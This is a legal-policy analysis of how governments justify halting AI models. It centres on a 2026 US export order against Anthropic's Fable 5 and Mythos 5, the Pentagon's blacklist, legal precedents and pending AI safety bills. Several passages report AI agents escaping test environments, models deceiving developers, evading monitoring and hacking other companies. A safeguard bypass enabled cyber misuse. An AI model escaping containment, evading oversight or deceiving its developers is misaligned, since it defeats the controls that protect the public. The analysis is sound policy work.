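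The reasoning in *Crane* suggests that ordinary penalties should usually be enough for companies, because companies can respond to the threat of a fine. But threats do not work if the company cannot control its own system, and nobody could carry them out after human extinction. Before halting a developer, the state might therefore have to show both that the developer's systems are dangerous and that the developer has serious difficulty controlling them. The escapes from test environments in 2026 are evidence of this difficulty, though a company should be able to rebut that evidence by showing that it has since fixed the problem.

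The greatest difference from preventive detention is that officials have no population of past cases from which to calculate an error rate. Suppose they know only that a project has between a 0.01% and a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe. If a warning test had 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, the share of its alarms that were true could be anywhere from 0.04% to 35%. In practice, officials would not know the sensitivity either, because nobody has tried the test on systems that went on to cause a catastrophe.

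Tools for predicting terrorism have a milder version of this problem. Few convicted extremists reoffend, and much of the research looks for traits that attackers share without checking how many harmless people also have them. AI researchers could avoid that mistake by recording how often a warning sign, such as an attempt to evade monitoring, appears in models that never cause harm. For smaller harms, such as intrusions into other companies' computers, they could eventually measure how often their predictions are wrong.

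Regular review of detention would be easy to copy for a halt on development, with the state having to justify the halt again each time. But a developer barred from all research will have nothing new to show the reviewers, just as a detainee without therapy has little chance to show that he has changed. A regulator that imposes a halt should therefore let the company continue safety research under supervision, provided the research does not itself create the danger.

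## Export controls and other national security orders

An export order can take effect within hours, on evidence that no court has seen and that the company may not have seen either. By contrast, when a state detains someone as dangerous, a judge usually hears both sides fairly soon. Governments defend the secrecy of export orders by arguing that a public hearing could show foreign enemies which technology matters and give them time to buy it before the order began. But secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether the predicted harm was likely, or whether it was the real reason for the order.

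### How the United States controls exports

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the US Commerce Department require a licence to send certain goods, software or technology abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes a control list showing which items need a licence for which countries. BIS can also require a licence for an unlisted item because of who will receive it or how they will use it, for example if the buyer is a foreign military intelligence service.

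The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as exporting it to that person's home country. Under this rule, an American company that gives controlled designs to a Chinese engineer visiting California has exported them to China.

BIS changes its control list by publishing a rule. It can act much faster by sending an is-informed letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence immediately. BIS has used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, and the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that Nvidia received one as recently as 2025. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the government does not make the letters public, though they often come before broader public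 restrictions. The speed makes sense for chips because a buyer who heard about a planned rule could stockpile them.

To send the kind of letter Anthropic received, BIS must find an "unacceptable risk" that foreign military intelligence will use the item. The regulation sets no minimum probability for an unacceptable risk and no standard of proof. Officials do not have to show their evidence to anyone outside the government before sending the letter.

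A company that disagrees can apply for a licence or appeal to the under secretary who runs BIS. Going to court is harder because the 2018 Act exempts export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law Americans usually use to challenge an agency. That law lets a judge overturn a decision that is arbitrary or lacks supporting evidence. A company can still argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, but a judge may be able to decide either point without asking whether the danger was real. Anyone who wilfully breaks the rules can go to prison for up to 20 years, even if no court has examined the forecast behind them.

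### Eighteen days offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, according to Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic's Fable*. It also released a related model, Mythos 5. The next day its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for mandatory testing of advanced models by outside experts.

Meanwhile, someone had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards against misuse for hacking. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, had raised concerns with the White House. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power.

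Commerce's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access either model. The law firm Spencer Fane says in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone.

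In late June, officials let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again, DW reports. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with officials on protocols for future models. Lutnick wrote, according to Fortune (2026), that the government had spent the two weeks making sure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, but he did not say what test it had failed in June and since passed.

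### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest account of the government's position. As Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated the bypass, and that the bypass could help make a cyber weapon work. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. By Sacks's account, Anthropic refused, and the government reluctantly issued the export order as a last resort.

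Anthropic replied that the technique had found only a few minor software flaws, all already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. Before the launch, the company, outside firms and the American and British governments had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, and nobody had found a method that defeated them broadly. Anthropic admitted that probably no developer can prevent every bypass. It argued that if one narrow bypass justified a recall, almost no company could release a new model.

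Both accounts could be partly right. The bypass might have helped an attacker, and the order might have done little to stop him because he could use another model. Suppose 95% of the attackers who lost access to Fable could do the same damage with a rival product. The order would then remove at most 5% of the risk, and the threshold probability would be 20 times as high as if Fable were the only such model.

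The order also took the models away from people using them for defence, including allied governments that were relying on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, adds that barring Anthropic's foreign staff might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw.

Officials could have tested Anthropic's main claim by giving rival models the same tasks. The company says that Commerce's letter gave no details of the concern and that officials described the evidence only verbally. Officials can easily defend keeping the details from the public, because publishing a working bypass could help criminals, but that reason does not justify withholding them from the developer, which needs them to repair the flaw.

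### Whether using a model is an export

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and lawyers soon found problems with it. Commerce had cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the order covered every foreigner, and Commerce did not say what military intelligence work the models made possible. An alleged link to China might have connected the order to the rule, but its role was still unclear after the withdrawal, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

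A more basic objection is that people who use Fable may not receive any controlled technology. A user types a prompt and gets an answer, but not the model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that make it work. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and has said that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as a release. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners who use American technology remotely, which suggests that existing law does not clearly cover such use.

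Commerce could argue that access may eventually transfer much of the technology, because a foreign laboratory can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the replies. But the essay compares this to reconstructing a program's readable source code from the version a computer runs, which is also possible but laborious, and BIS does not treat giving a foreigner the runnable version as a deemed export. Commerce could also argue that some individual replies might be controlled technology, such as information needed to develop hacking tools. That would support restricting those replies, but not necessarily the whole model, unless Anthropic's filters could not separate them from the rest.

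Rozenshtein calls the legal basis plausible on its face. The order's defenders can fairly say that Congress wrote these powers broadly because it could not foresee which technologies would become dangerous. But that breadth also lets officials apply a power designed for one danger to a very different one, even if no one has decided what evidence the new use requires.

### The lawsuit and the hearing

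Legion LegalTech, a company that had built its product on Fable 5, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June to have the order set aside. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026) reports that Legion accused Commerce of exceeding its powers under the 2018 Act. Legion also cited a law that stops the president from using emergency economic powers to restrict "informational materials". Commerce withdrew the order a week later, which gave it a strong argument that the court had nothing left to decide. No court is known to have ruled on Legion's claims.

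Anthropic, which received the letter, did not bring this case. It needed officials' goodwill to get its models back, and it was already fighting the Pentagon in two courts. A developer in that position may reasonably prefer to negotiate, so an agency can obtain concessions with a weak argument that no judge examines.

In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the factual basis of the risk finding and the reports of any tests. They also asked whether rival models had the same capability, and whether Commerce had held them to the same standard. Commerce's letter had relied partly on a provision about emerging technologies, and the members asked whether the department had followed that provision's interagency and public notice process.

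Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, confirmed in testimony in July that there had been no interagency review and said none was required (S&P Global, 2026). The departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licences, but BIS does not need their formal approval to send an is-informed letter. Kessler declined to say whether Jassy had contacted the White House. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of Commerce, was responsible for such assessments.

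Kessler's answer may be correct for letters about military intelligence, but it does not explain why Commerce could also use the emerging-technology provision without the process the members had asked about. Review by other departments would also have had a practical benefit, because officials who had not heard the original warning and had no stake in the decision to act on it could have asked for the comparison with rival models.

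*Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that he presented the episode as a step towards objective standards for the whole industry. He also told the committee that companies now know BIS has tools it can use if they do not follow the voluntary framework for sharing new models. A company that shares a model after hearing this is responding at least partly to a threat.

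### The Pentagon's blacklist

Some observers suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic. Less than four months before the Fable order, the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier from sensitive defence systems.

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the department demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to let Claude be used for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he said, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without those limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second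 that it is indispensable.

On 27 February, shortly before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation a little over an hour later. The department relied on two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in separate courts.

On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic, holding in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its criticism. The government's only explanation was a four-page memo, in which it claimed that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. By the time of the ruling, the government had backed away from the memo's main technical claim, that Anthropic could interfere with Claude after delivering it. It also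 conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

Judge Rita Lin also compared what officials said with what they did. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, the official who wrote the memo told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing a contract. In April, the government was discussing how to use an earlier Mythos model. Justice Marshall drew a similar inference in *Salerno*, where prosecutors had called a man too dangerous for bail but released him once he became an informant.

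In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation of Anthropic on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that a dispute over Claude's use in a military operation had left the department unsure that it would perform as needed. He held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation.

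The wording of the statutes explains part of the difference. The statute at issue in California concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", while the one in Washington covers "any person" who may manipulate a system to disrupt its use, which can more easily include a supplier that limits its own product. The judges also drew different conclusions from similar facts. Lin noted that when Claude refused a public health agency's requests, the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem.

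The D.C. Circuit had already refused in April to suspend the designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court described the harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company and weighed it against judicial interference with the military's supply of AI during a war. This comparison considers the harm from each possible error but doesn't estimate how likely Anthropic was to disrupt anything.

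On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The California ruling provides some evidence about the June order, but it is limited. The same administration restricted the same company twice in four months, and Hegseth celebrated the export order as proof that he had been right to expel Anthropic. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. But a different department sent the June letter, after a specific technical warning, and lifted the restriction within three weeks. Officials also asked OpenAI to limit its release of GPT-5.6 that month, which suggests they were worried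 about more than one company. Commerce could have addressed much of the suspicion by publishing even a summary comparing Fable with its rivals.

### The hydrogen bomb article

American courts have examined security predictions more closely when an order restricts speech. In 1979 The Progressive, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland that explained how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to secrets and had pieced the design together from public sources, interviews and tours of weapons plants. The government asked a federal judge to stop publication, arguing that the article would help other countries build the bomb.

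The Supreme Court had set a demanding test eight years earlier, when it let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In an influential opinion, Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government could block publication only if the disclosure would "surely" cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the nation.

In *United States v. The Progressive*, Judge Robert Warren said the government had met this test, and he blocked the article. He relied on sworn statements from cabinet members and weapons scientists, although experts for the magazine said the information was already public. He accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but he was persuaded that the article "could possibly" help a medium-sized country build one faster. That is a much weaker finding than the "surely" in the test.

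Warren reasoned that wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe its freedom, but wrongly ruling against the government might open the way to nuclear annihilation, which would make the right to publish worthless. *Dennis* used the same reasoning, in which a large enough harm makes up for almost any improbability. Warren also had to consider how much of the danger the order would remove. Here the magazine had a good case, because a government able to build a hydrogen bomb could also get the information by consulting encyclopedias and hiring physicists.

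The order failed within six months. In September a small newspaper in Madison published a letter in which Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, gave much of the same information. The government dropped the case the next day, and The Progressive published the article that November.

Because the order failed, the prediction could be tested. Nobody has shown that the article helped any country build a hydrogen bomb. The test is weak, since a government that had used the article would be unlikely to admit it, but after more than 45 years the lack of evidence counts somewhat against the prediction.

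### Encryption code as speech

In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method and its source code. The State Department told him he needed a licence because encryption counted as a weapon. He sued, and President Clinton moved most encryption controls to the Commerce Department while the case was under way. Officials feared that foreign governments and terrorists would encrypt messages that American intelligence agencies could then no longer read.

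In May 1999, in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, two of three appeal judges in San Francisco ruled for Bernstein. They held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, so a licensing system for it has to meet the standards for censorship. Those standards require that officials decide quickly, that a court can promptly review their decision, and that the government bears the burden of defending it. The export rules met none of these conditions. They let officials refuse a licence whenever they thought an export might harm national security, and offered no judicial review.

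The judges asked whether anyone independent could check the intelligence agencies' prediction, a question a judge can answer without access to secrets. They never decided whether the prediction was correct. They also noticed that the rules let people export the same code in a printed book, which anybody could type into a computer, so the controls could have removed only part of any real danger.

The appeals court withdrew the ruling that autumn to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. As with Legion, officials changed the policy before a final ruling could bind them. A judge dismissed the rest of the case in 2003, after the government said it would not enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein.

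The predicted harm partly came true. Strong encryption spread around the world, and police and intelligence agencies complain that it hides criminals and spies from them. It also protects online banking and private messages, a benefit officials had given less weight. Foreign programmers were already writing good encryption software in the 1990s, so American controls would probably only have delayed its spread.

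AI developers could more easily rely on *Bernstein* for published training code than for a finished model, because programmers read source code to learn how something works, while nobody wrote a model's weights line by line and hardly anyone can read them. Courts also haven't settled whether a model's answers are speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's death, declined to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output was speech.

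### TikTok and forecasts made by Congress

In 2024 Congress passed a law banning TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *TikTok v. Garland* in January 2025. The government argued that China could use TikTok to spy on the app's roughly 170 million American users, because Chinese law can force companies to hand over data, but it had not shown that China had done so.

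The justices assumed the law restricted speech, but applied a more lenient test than the one in the Pentagon Papers case because Congress was concerned with who controlled the app, not with what people said on it. The government had to show that the law served an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and did not restrict much more speech than necessary. The justices said they owed substantial respect to the government's informed judgment about national security, and that lawmakers often have to forecast events without complete evidence.

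The Supreme Court accepted a forecast based on a causal argument with evidence for its early steps. China had spent years collecting data about Americans, it could legally demand ByteDance's data, and TikTok collected a great deal of it. Only the last step, that China would use TikTok to get Americans' data, was a prediction. TikTok objected that other apps also gather sensitive data. The Court replied that Congress need not address every part of a problem at once, and that TikTok's size and foreign ownership justified treating it differently.

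The government had also given the Court classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers could not see, but the justices did not rely on it. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately that he was glad of this. TikTok could therefore challenge the evidence for the forecast, though it did not succeed in refuting it.

Later events cast doubt on how urgent the danger was. President Trump declined to enforce the law for a year while his officials negotiated a sale. In January 2026, a joint venture with mostly American owners took over TikTok's American data, and ByteDance kept a stake of just under 20%. No public evidence emerged during that year that China had exploited the data, but spying of this kind is meant to stay hidden. The president's inaction shows only that he, unlike Congress, considered the risk tolerable for a year.

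An AI order could have as good a basis as the TikTok law. Commerce could have cited the demonstrated bypass, shown that other models did not offer the same help, and identified foreign groups trying to use it. But Congress passed the TikTok law after years of negotiation, and the law gave the owner 270 days to comply. The deference courts gave it is much harder to justify for a letter that one department wrote in private and enforced the same evening.

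### Checking secret evidence

Judges can keep evidence secret without taking officials' word for it. In *The Progressive*, the magazine's lawyers could read secret filings if they did not show them to their clients. That was unfair to Morland, who could have explained where he had found each fact, but it let someone outside the government test the evidence. A court reviewing an AI order could likewise let cleared lawyers and independent engineers examine a bypass and try it on other models.

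The need to act quickly is a better reason to skip a hearing before an order than to skip one soon afterwards. When a federal court issues a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, the order normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it. Congress could apply the same limit to is-informed letters about AI models and require Commerce to give the developer its evidence on the first day. Officials could still stop a dangerous release within hours. The June 2026 order would have needed a judge's approval to continue past June 26, four days before officials withdrew it.

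The Pentagon's statute includes some safeguards that the export law lacks. Before excluding a supplier, an agency head must normally give it notice and a chance to respond, though officials can delay the notice in an emergency. The agency head must also find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The supplier can then challenge the exclusion directly in a federal appeals court. These requirements did not prevent the designation of Anthropic, but they produced a written decision that judges could examine, and one of the three judges thought it unlawful.

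War on the Rocks has published a proposal for a separate agency with legal powers to review the security of AI models. Such an agency would be less exposed to politics if its members had fixed terms and tested every comparable model in the same way. Its staff would probably still need to keep some findings secret, but requiring them to record which rival models they tested, and to give that record to a court, would make it much harder to single out a company for its opinions.

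## The evidence that technology-safety laws require before regulators may intervene

The export rule behind the order against Anthropic sets no standard of proof, but most safety laws do. They also specify who must produce the evidence. Some require the regulator to show that a product is dangerous before restricting it, while others require the developer to show that it is safe before selling it.

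### Who has to produce the evidence

American drug law began to shift the burden of proof to developers after more than 100 people died in 1937 from a liquid medicine that a company had made with diethylene glycol, a poison. No law required safety tests, and officials could seize the bottles only because the label called the medicine an "elixir", which wrongly implied that it contained alcohol. In 1938 Congress made manufacturers submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. Since 1962 they have also had to show that the drug works, through "adequate and well-controlled investigations".

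A company that wants to run a nuclear reactor in the United States must give the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reasonable assurance that the public will have adequate protection. The company can't test this by causing meltdowns, so it submits engineering analyses of how the plant could fail.

The burden of proof matters most when evidence is scarce, because the side that bears it loses. For example, a state could never intervene if it first had to prove that AI will cause extinction, nor could a developer ever start work if it had to prove that it won't.

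Drug approval mostly avoids this deadlock because trials can supply the evidence. If 3,000 patients take a drug and it kills none of them, it is unlikely to kill more than 1 in 1,000. An AI developer can run a comparable trial to test whether a model helps novices plan a cyberattack, but it can't run one to test whether some future model will end humanity.

Making developers prove safety can also keep useful products off the market. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 US drug rules had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. Critics answered that the number was already falling before 1962 and that many of the drugs that never reached the market might not have worked.

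### Lead in petrol

The US Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. In 1973 the agency ordered gradual cuts in the lead that refiners added to petrol. Lead was known to be poisonous in large amounts, but people also absorbed it from food, water and paint, and no single study proved that the lead from cars was making anyone ill. The Ethyl Corporation, which made lead additives, sued the agency.

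In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the EPA's limits on lead in gasoline by five votes to four. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that a danger is less than a proven harm, so an agency with a duty to prevent danger may act before anyone can prove the harm. Where scientific knowledge was still developing, he would not demand "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect". He accepted evidence from many studies that supported the same conclusion, even though each was inconclusive.

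Wright also refused to set a fixed probability. He held that a small risk of a great harm can endanger the public as much as a large risk of a small one. The threshold formula and *Dennis* use the same reasoning. But Wright insisted that the agency draw its conclusion rationally from studies, which he reviewed at length, whereas the judges in *Dennis* had no studies to examine.

Later evidence supported the agency. Between 1976 and 1980, the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by about 37%, closely following the fall in lead from petrol. Researchers could still gather evidence after this preventive action because they could measure the effect of each cut on millions of people.

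### Benzene and significant risk

Benzene, a chemical in petrol and many industrial processes, causes leukaemia at high exposures. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit for workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It had little evidence about the risk at 10 parts per million, but its policy was to assume that no exposure to a carcinogen is safe and to set the lowest limit that industry could achieve.

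The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980, in what is usually called the *Benzene* case. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of the five justices in the majority, held that OSHA first had to show that the old limit more likely than not left workers facing a significant risk. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from breathing petrol vapour significant.

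Unlike *Addington*, the test therefore sets both a size of risk and a standard of proof. An agency could act if it was 51% sure of a one-in-a-thousand risk. Stevens also said that the requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket", and he let the agency make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them.

By that measure, a 1% chance of extinction would far exceed the threshold for a significant risk. But it would be hard to show that the risk is probably that high. A survey of experts whose answers range from zero to near certainty would be weak evidence, and there would be no animal studies or exposure records to support it.

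Justice Thurgood Marshall objected in dissent that the plurality had made workers bear the burden of medical uncertainty. OSHA took seven years to produce a risk assessment and restore the limit of 1 part per million, this time with a better justification. It estimated that a working lifetime at the looser limit in force until then would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers. William Nicholson and Philip Landrigan, specialists in occupational health, calculated in 1989 that the delay would eventually cause between 30 and 490 deaths.

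### Antibiotics in animal feed

European courts have tried to define the minimum evidence regulators need before they can intervene. Farmers used to add virginiamycin, an antibiotic, to feed because it made animals grow faster. Scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant to it and pass that resistance on to bacteria that infect people, which would make related human medicines useless. In 1998 the Council of the European Union banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotic feed additives, and Pfizer, the only producer of virginiamycin, sued.

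In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the EU's Court of First Instance upheld a ban on a feed additive even though the EU's own scientific committee had advised that it posed no immediate risk in Denmark, the country that had first raised concerns. The court held that officials may depart from their advisers' opinion if they give reasons of at least the same scientific standard. They don't have to wait until people fall ill or the science is conclusive.

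But a ban may not rest on a "purely hypothetical" risk, which the court described as conjecture that nobody has scientifically verified. The evidence available at the time must adequately support the risk. Under the ruling, independent experts assess the danger as thoroughly as they can, and elected institutions decide how much danger is acceptable. Those institutions may not aim for zero risk, since no product could meet that standard.

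The ban in *Pfizer* survived because evidence supported several steps of the causal argument. Researchers had found resistant bacteria in animals and in people, and an experiment on rats suggested that resistance could pass from one kind of bacterium to another in the gut. It remained uncertain how often this harmed patients. Rules on secure testing of AI agents could now meet the same standard, because agents have escaped. Before upholding a ban, a court following *Pfizer* would have to decide how much conjecture to accept about the later steps in the causal argument.

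### The reactor at Kalkar

Proof of safety can also be impossible to provide. In the 1970s West Germany was building a fast breeder reactor, which makes more nuclear fuel than it burns, at Kalkar. Critics feared accidents worse than those of ordinary plants, and a nearby farmer challenged the reactor's permit. German law allowed a licence only if the operator had taken the precautions against damage that the current state of science and technology required.

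The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the law in August 1978. It ruled that officials must refuse a licence unless, on the best current knowledge, serious damage is practically impossible. If a precaution is scientifically necessary but engineers cannot yet build it, the operator gets no licence. But the court did not require absolute certainty, because it thought such a requirement would rule out almost every technology. It held that all citizens have to bear the risk that remains beyond the limits of "practical reason", since nobody can exclude it.

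Residual risk is what remains after experts have looked for ways a plant could fail and found that precautions deal with them. A risk that many of the relevant experts put at 5% or 10% is not residual in this sense, even if others put it near zero. A frontier developer could not meet the Kalkar standard for loss of control today.

The court also held that parliament had to decide whether to allow nuclear power, and had to reconsider that decision if new developments undermined it. Builders finished the Kalkar reactor in 1985, but the state government never granted the last permit, and the owners abandoned it in 1991. A licensing requirement can therefore block a technology even when no one has proved it dangerous.

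### The triggers in existing AI law

The EU's AI Act comes closest to the *Pfizer* approach. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, though the developer may try to rebut this. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Independent scientists on an official panel can prompt a test by warning of a "concrete identifiable risk".

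The Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk only if its tests have raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, the Act attaches this condition only to risk-reduction measures. Under the same article, the Commission may restrict or recall a model whenever that is necessary and appropriate. A company can challenge an order in the EU courts, which would probably apply *Pfizer* and ask for evidence. The article sets no expiry date for orders. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so its powers may not cover a model that escapes from a laboratory.

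Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, evidence can trigger a duty to report, but officials have no power to stop a model. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation but must prove it in court. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

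Under California's SB 53 as enacted, loss of control counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. An agent that broke out of a test and hacked another company without hurting anyone would qualify only under a separate clause on models that deceive their developers. California is still working out how to apply the law, and *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, predicts that the state's choices will influence other governments.

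The June 2026 federal framework is voluntary, so it doesn't require anyone to prove anything. In September, six companies signed a further pledge on internal controls and independent audits, which Duball describes as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December. A company that breaks a voluntary promise won't be fined, but it still faces the threat of another export order.

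### The bills before Congress

Several members of Congress want to replace this arrangement with legal duties. The oldest of the five proposals below is a bill that Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced days after an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment in July (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders's September bill would also create a Cabinet-level department for AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the other three, which would each set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department.

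| Proposal | What would have to be shown | Who would judge it | What the state could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieu–Moran "kill switch" bill | An emergency, such as loss of control | Department of Homeland Security | Order a shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for refusal |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | That a model falls short of government standards or is unacceptably dangerous | Government evaluators inside companies, and the Commerce Secretary | Block a model, or limit how fast capabilities grow |
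| MONITOR Act | That a model deserves approval, before its release | Independent verifiers and the new regulator | Refuse approval |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | That a model is dangerous | Independent verifiers and the new regulator | Block the model, but set no binding safety standards |
| Sanders bill | Nothing about any particular model | Congress, in advance | Ban superintelligence permanently |

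None of these proposals is law. Eleven AI bills passed House committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act only on 3 December, and the SAFE AI Act is still a draft.

MONITOR puts the burden of proof on the developer, as drug law does. The kill-switch bill puts it on the state, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would define much of what triggers intervention by deciding which companies, models and incidents count. The SAFE AI Act combines the two approaches. Developers would have to pass tests before using a model even internally, and officials could also halt a model in an emergency. They could use that emergency power only against a "serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline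 For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). This standard resembles the imminence rule in *Brandenburg* and would suit a rogue agent better than a danger that builds up over years.

The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the draft's other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Until then, officials could stop a model without the standards and evaluators they should rely on to decide when to do so.

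The Sanders bill does not require regulators to show evidence of danger before they intervene, because Congress would already have decided that intervention was justified. Under the reasoning in *Kalkar*, that decision belongs to a legislature, not a regulator. But someone would still have to decide whether a given project was heading towards superintelligence, so people would probably argue about what counts as superintelligence instead of about the evidence of danger.

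Appeals should be easier than under export law because, unless Congress provided otherwise, a company could ask a federal court to overturn an order that was arbitrary or lacked supporting evidence. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that senators negotiating a separate bill wanted to guarantee that any decision to block a model could be challenged in court. How long an order may last has received less attention, although emergency shutdowns need an expiry date more than other measures do.

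### A probability in the statute

Most of these triggers do not require an estimate of the probability of a catastrophe. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Lori Trahan has since revised, would have required one. Outside verifiers would have had to judge whether a developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defined these as levels at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both.

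This provision puts something close to the threshold formula into law. It gives the right answer if the verifier knows the probabilities. Otherwise the verifier has to supply a credence, which the statute then treats as a finding about a company.

To keep verifiers honest, the July text required the regulator to revoke the licence of any verifier that passed a model whose risks turned out to be unacceptable. A verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, which the developer then ignored. Because the penalty applies only to false negatives, verifiers have a reason to overstate doubtful risks. This may not cancel out the incentive to understate them that a verifier has if it depends on developers' fees.

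### If-then commitments

An alternative is to agree now on what will happen if a model shows a particular ability. Holden Karnofsky set out this idea in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must make sure that users cannot easily get that help from it. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer must delay release or even further development. Several leading companies adopted such policies from 2023 onwards.

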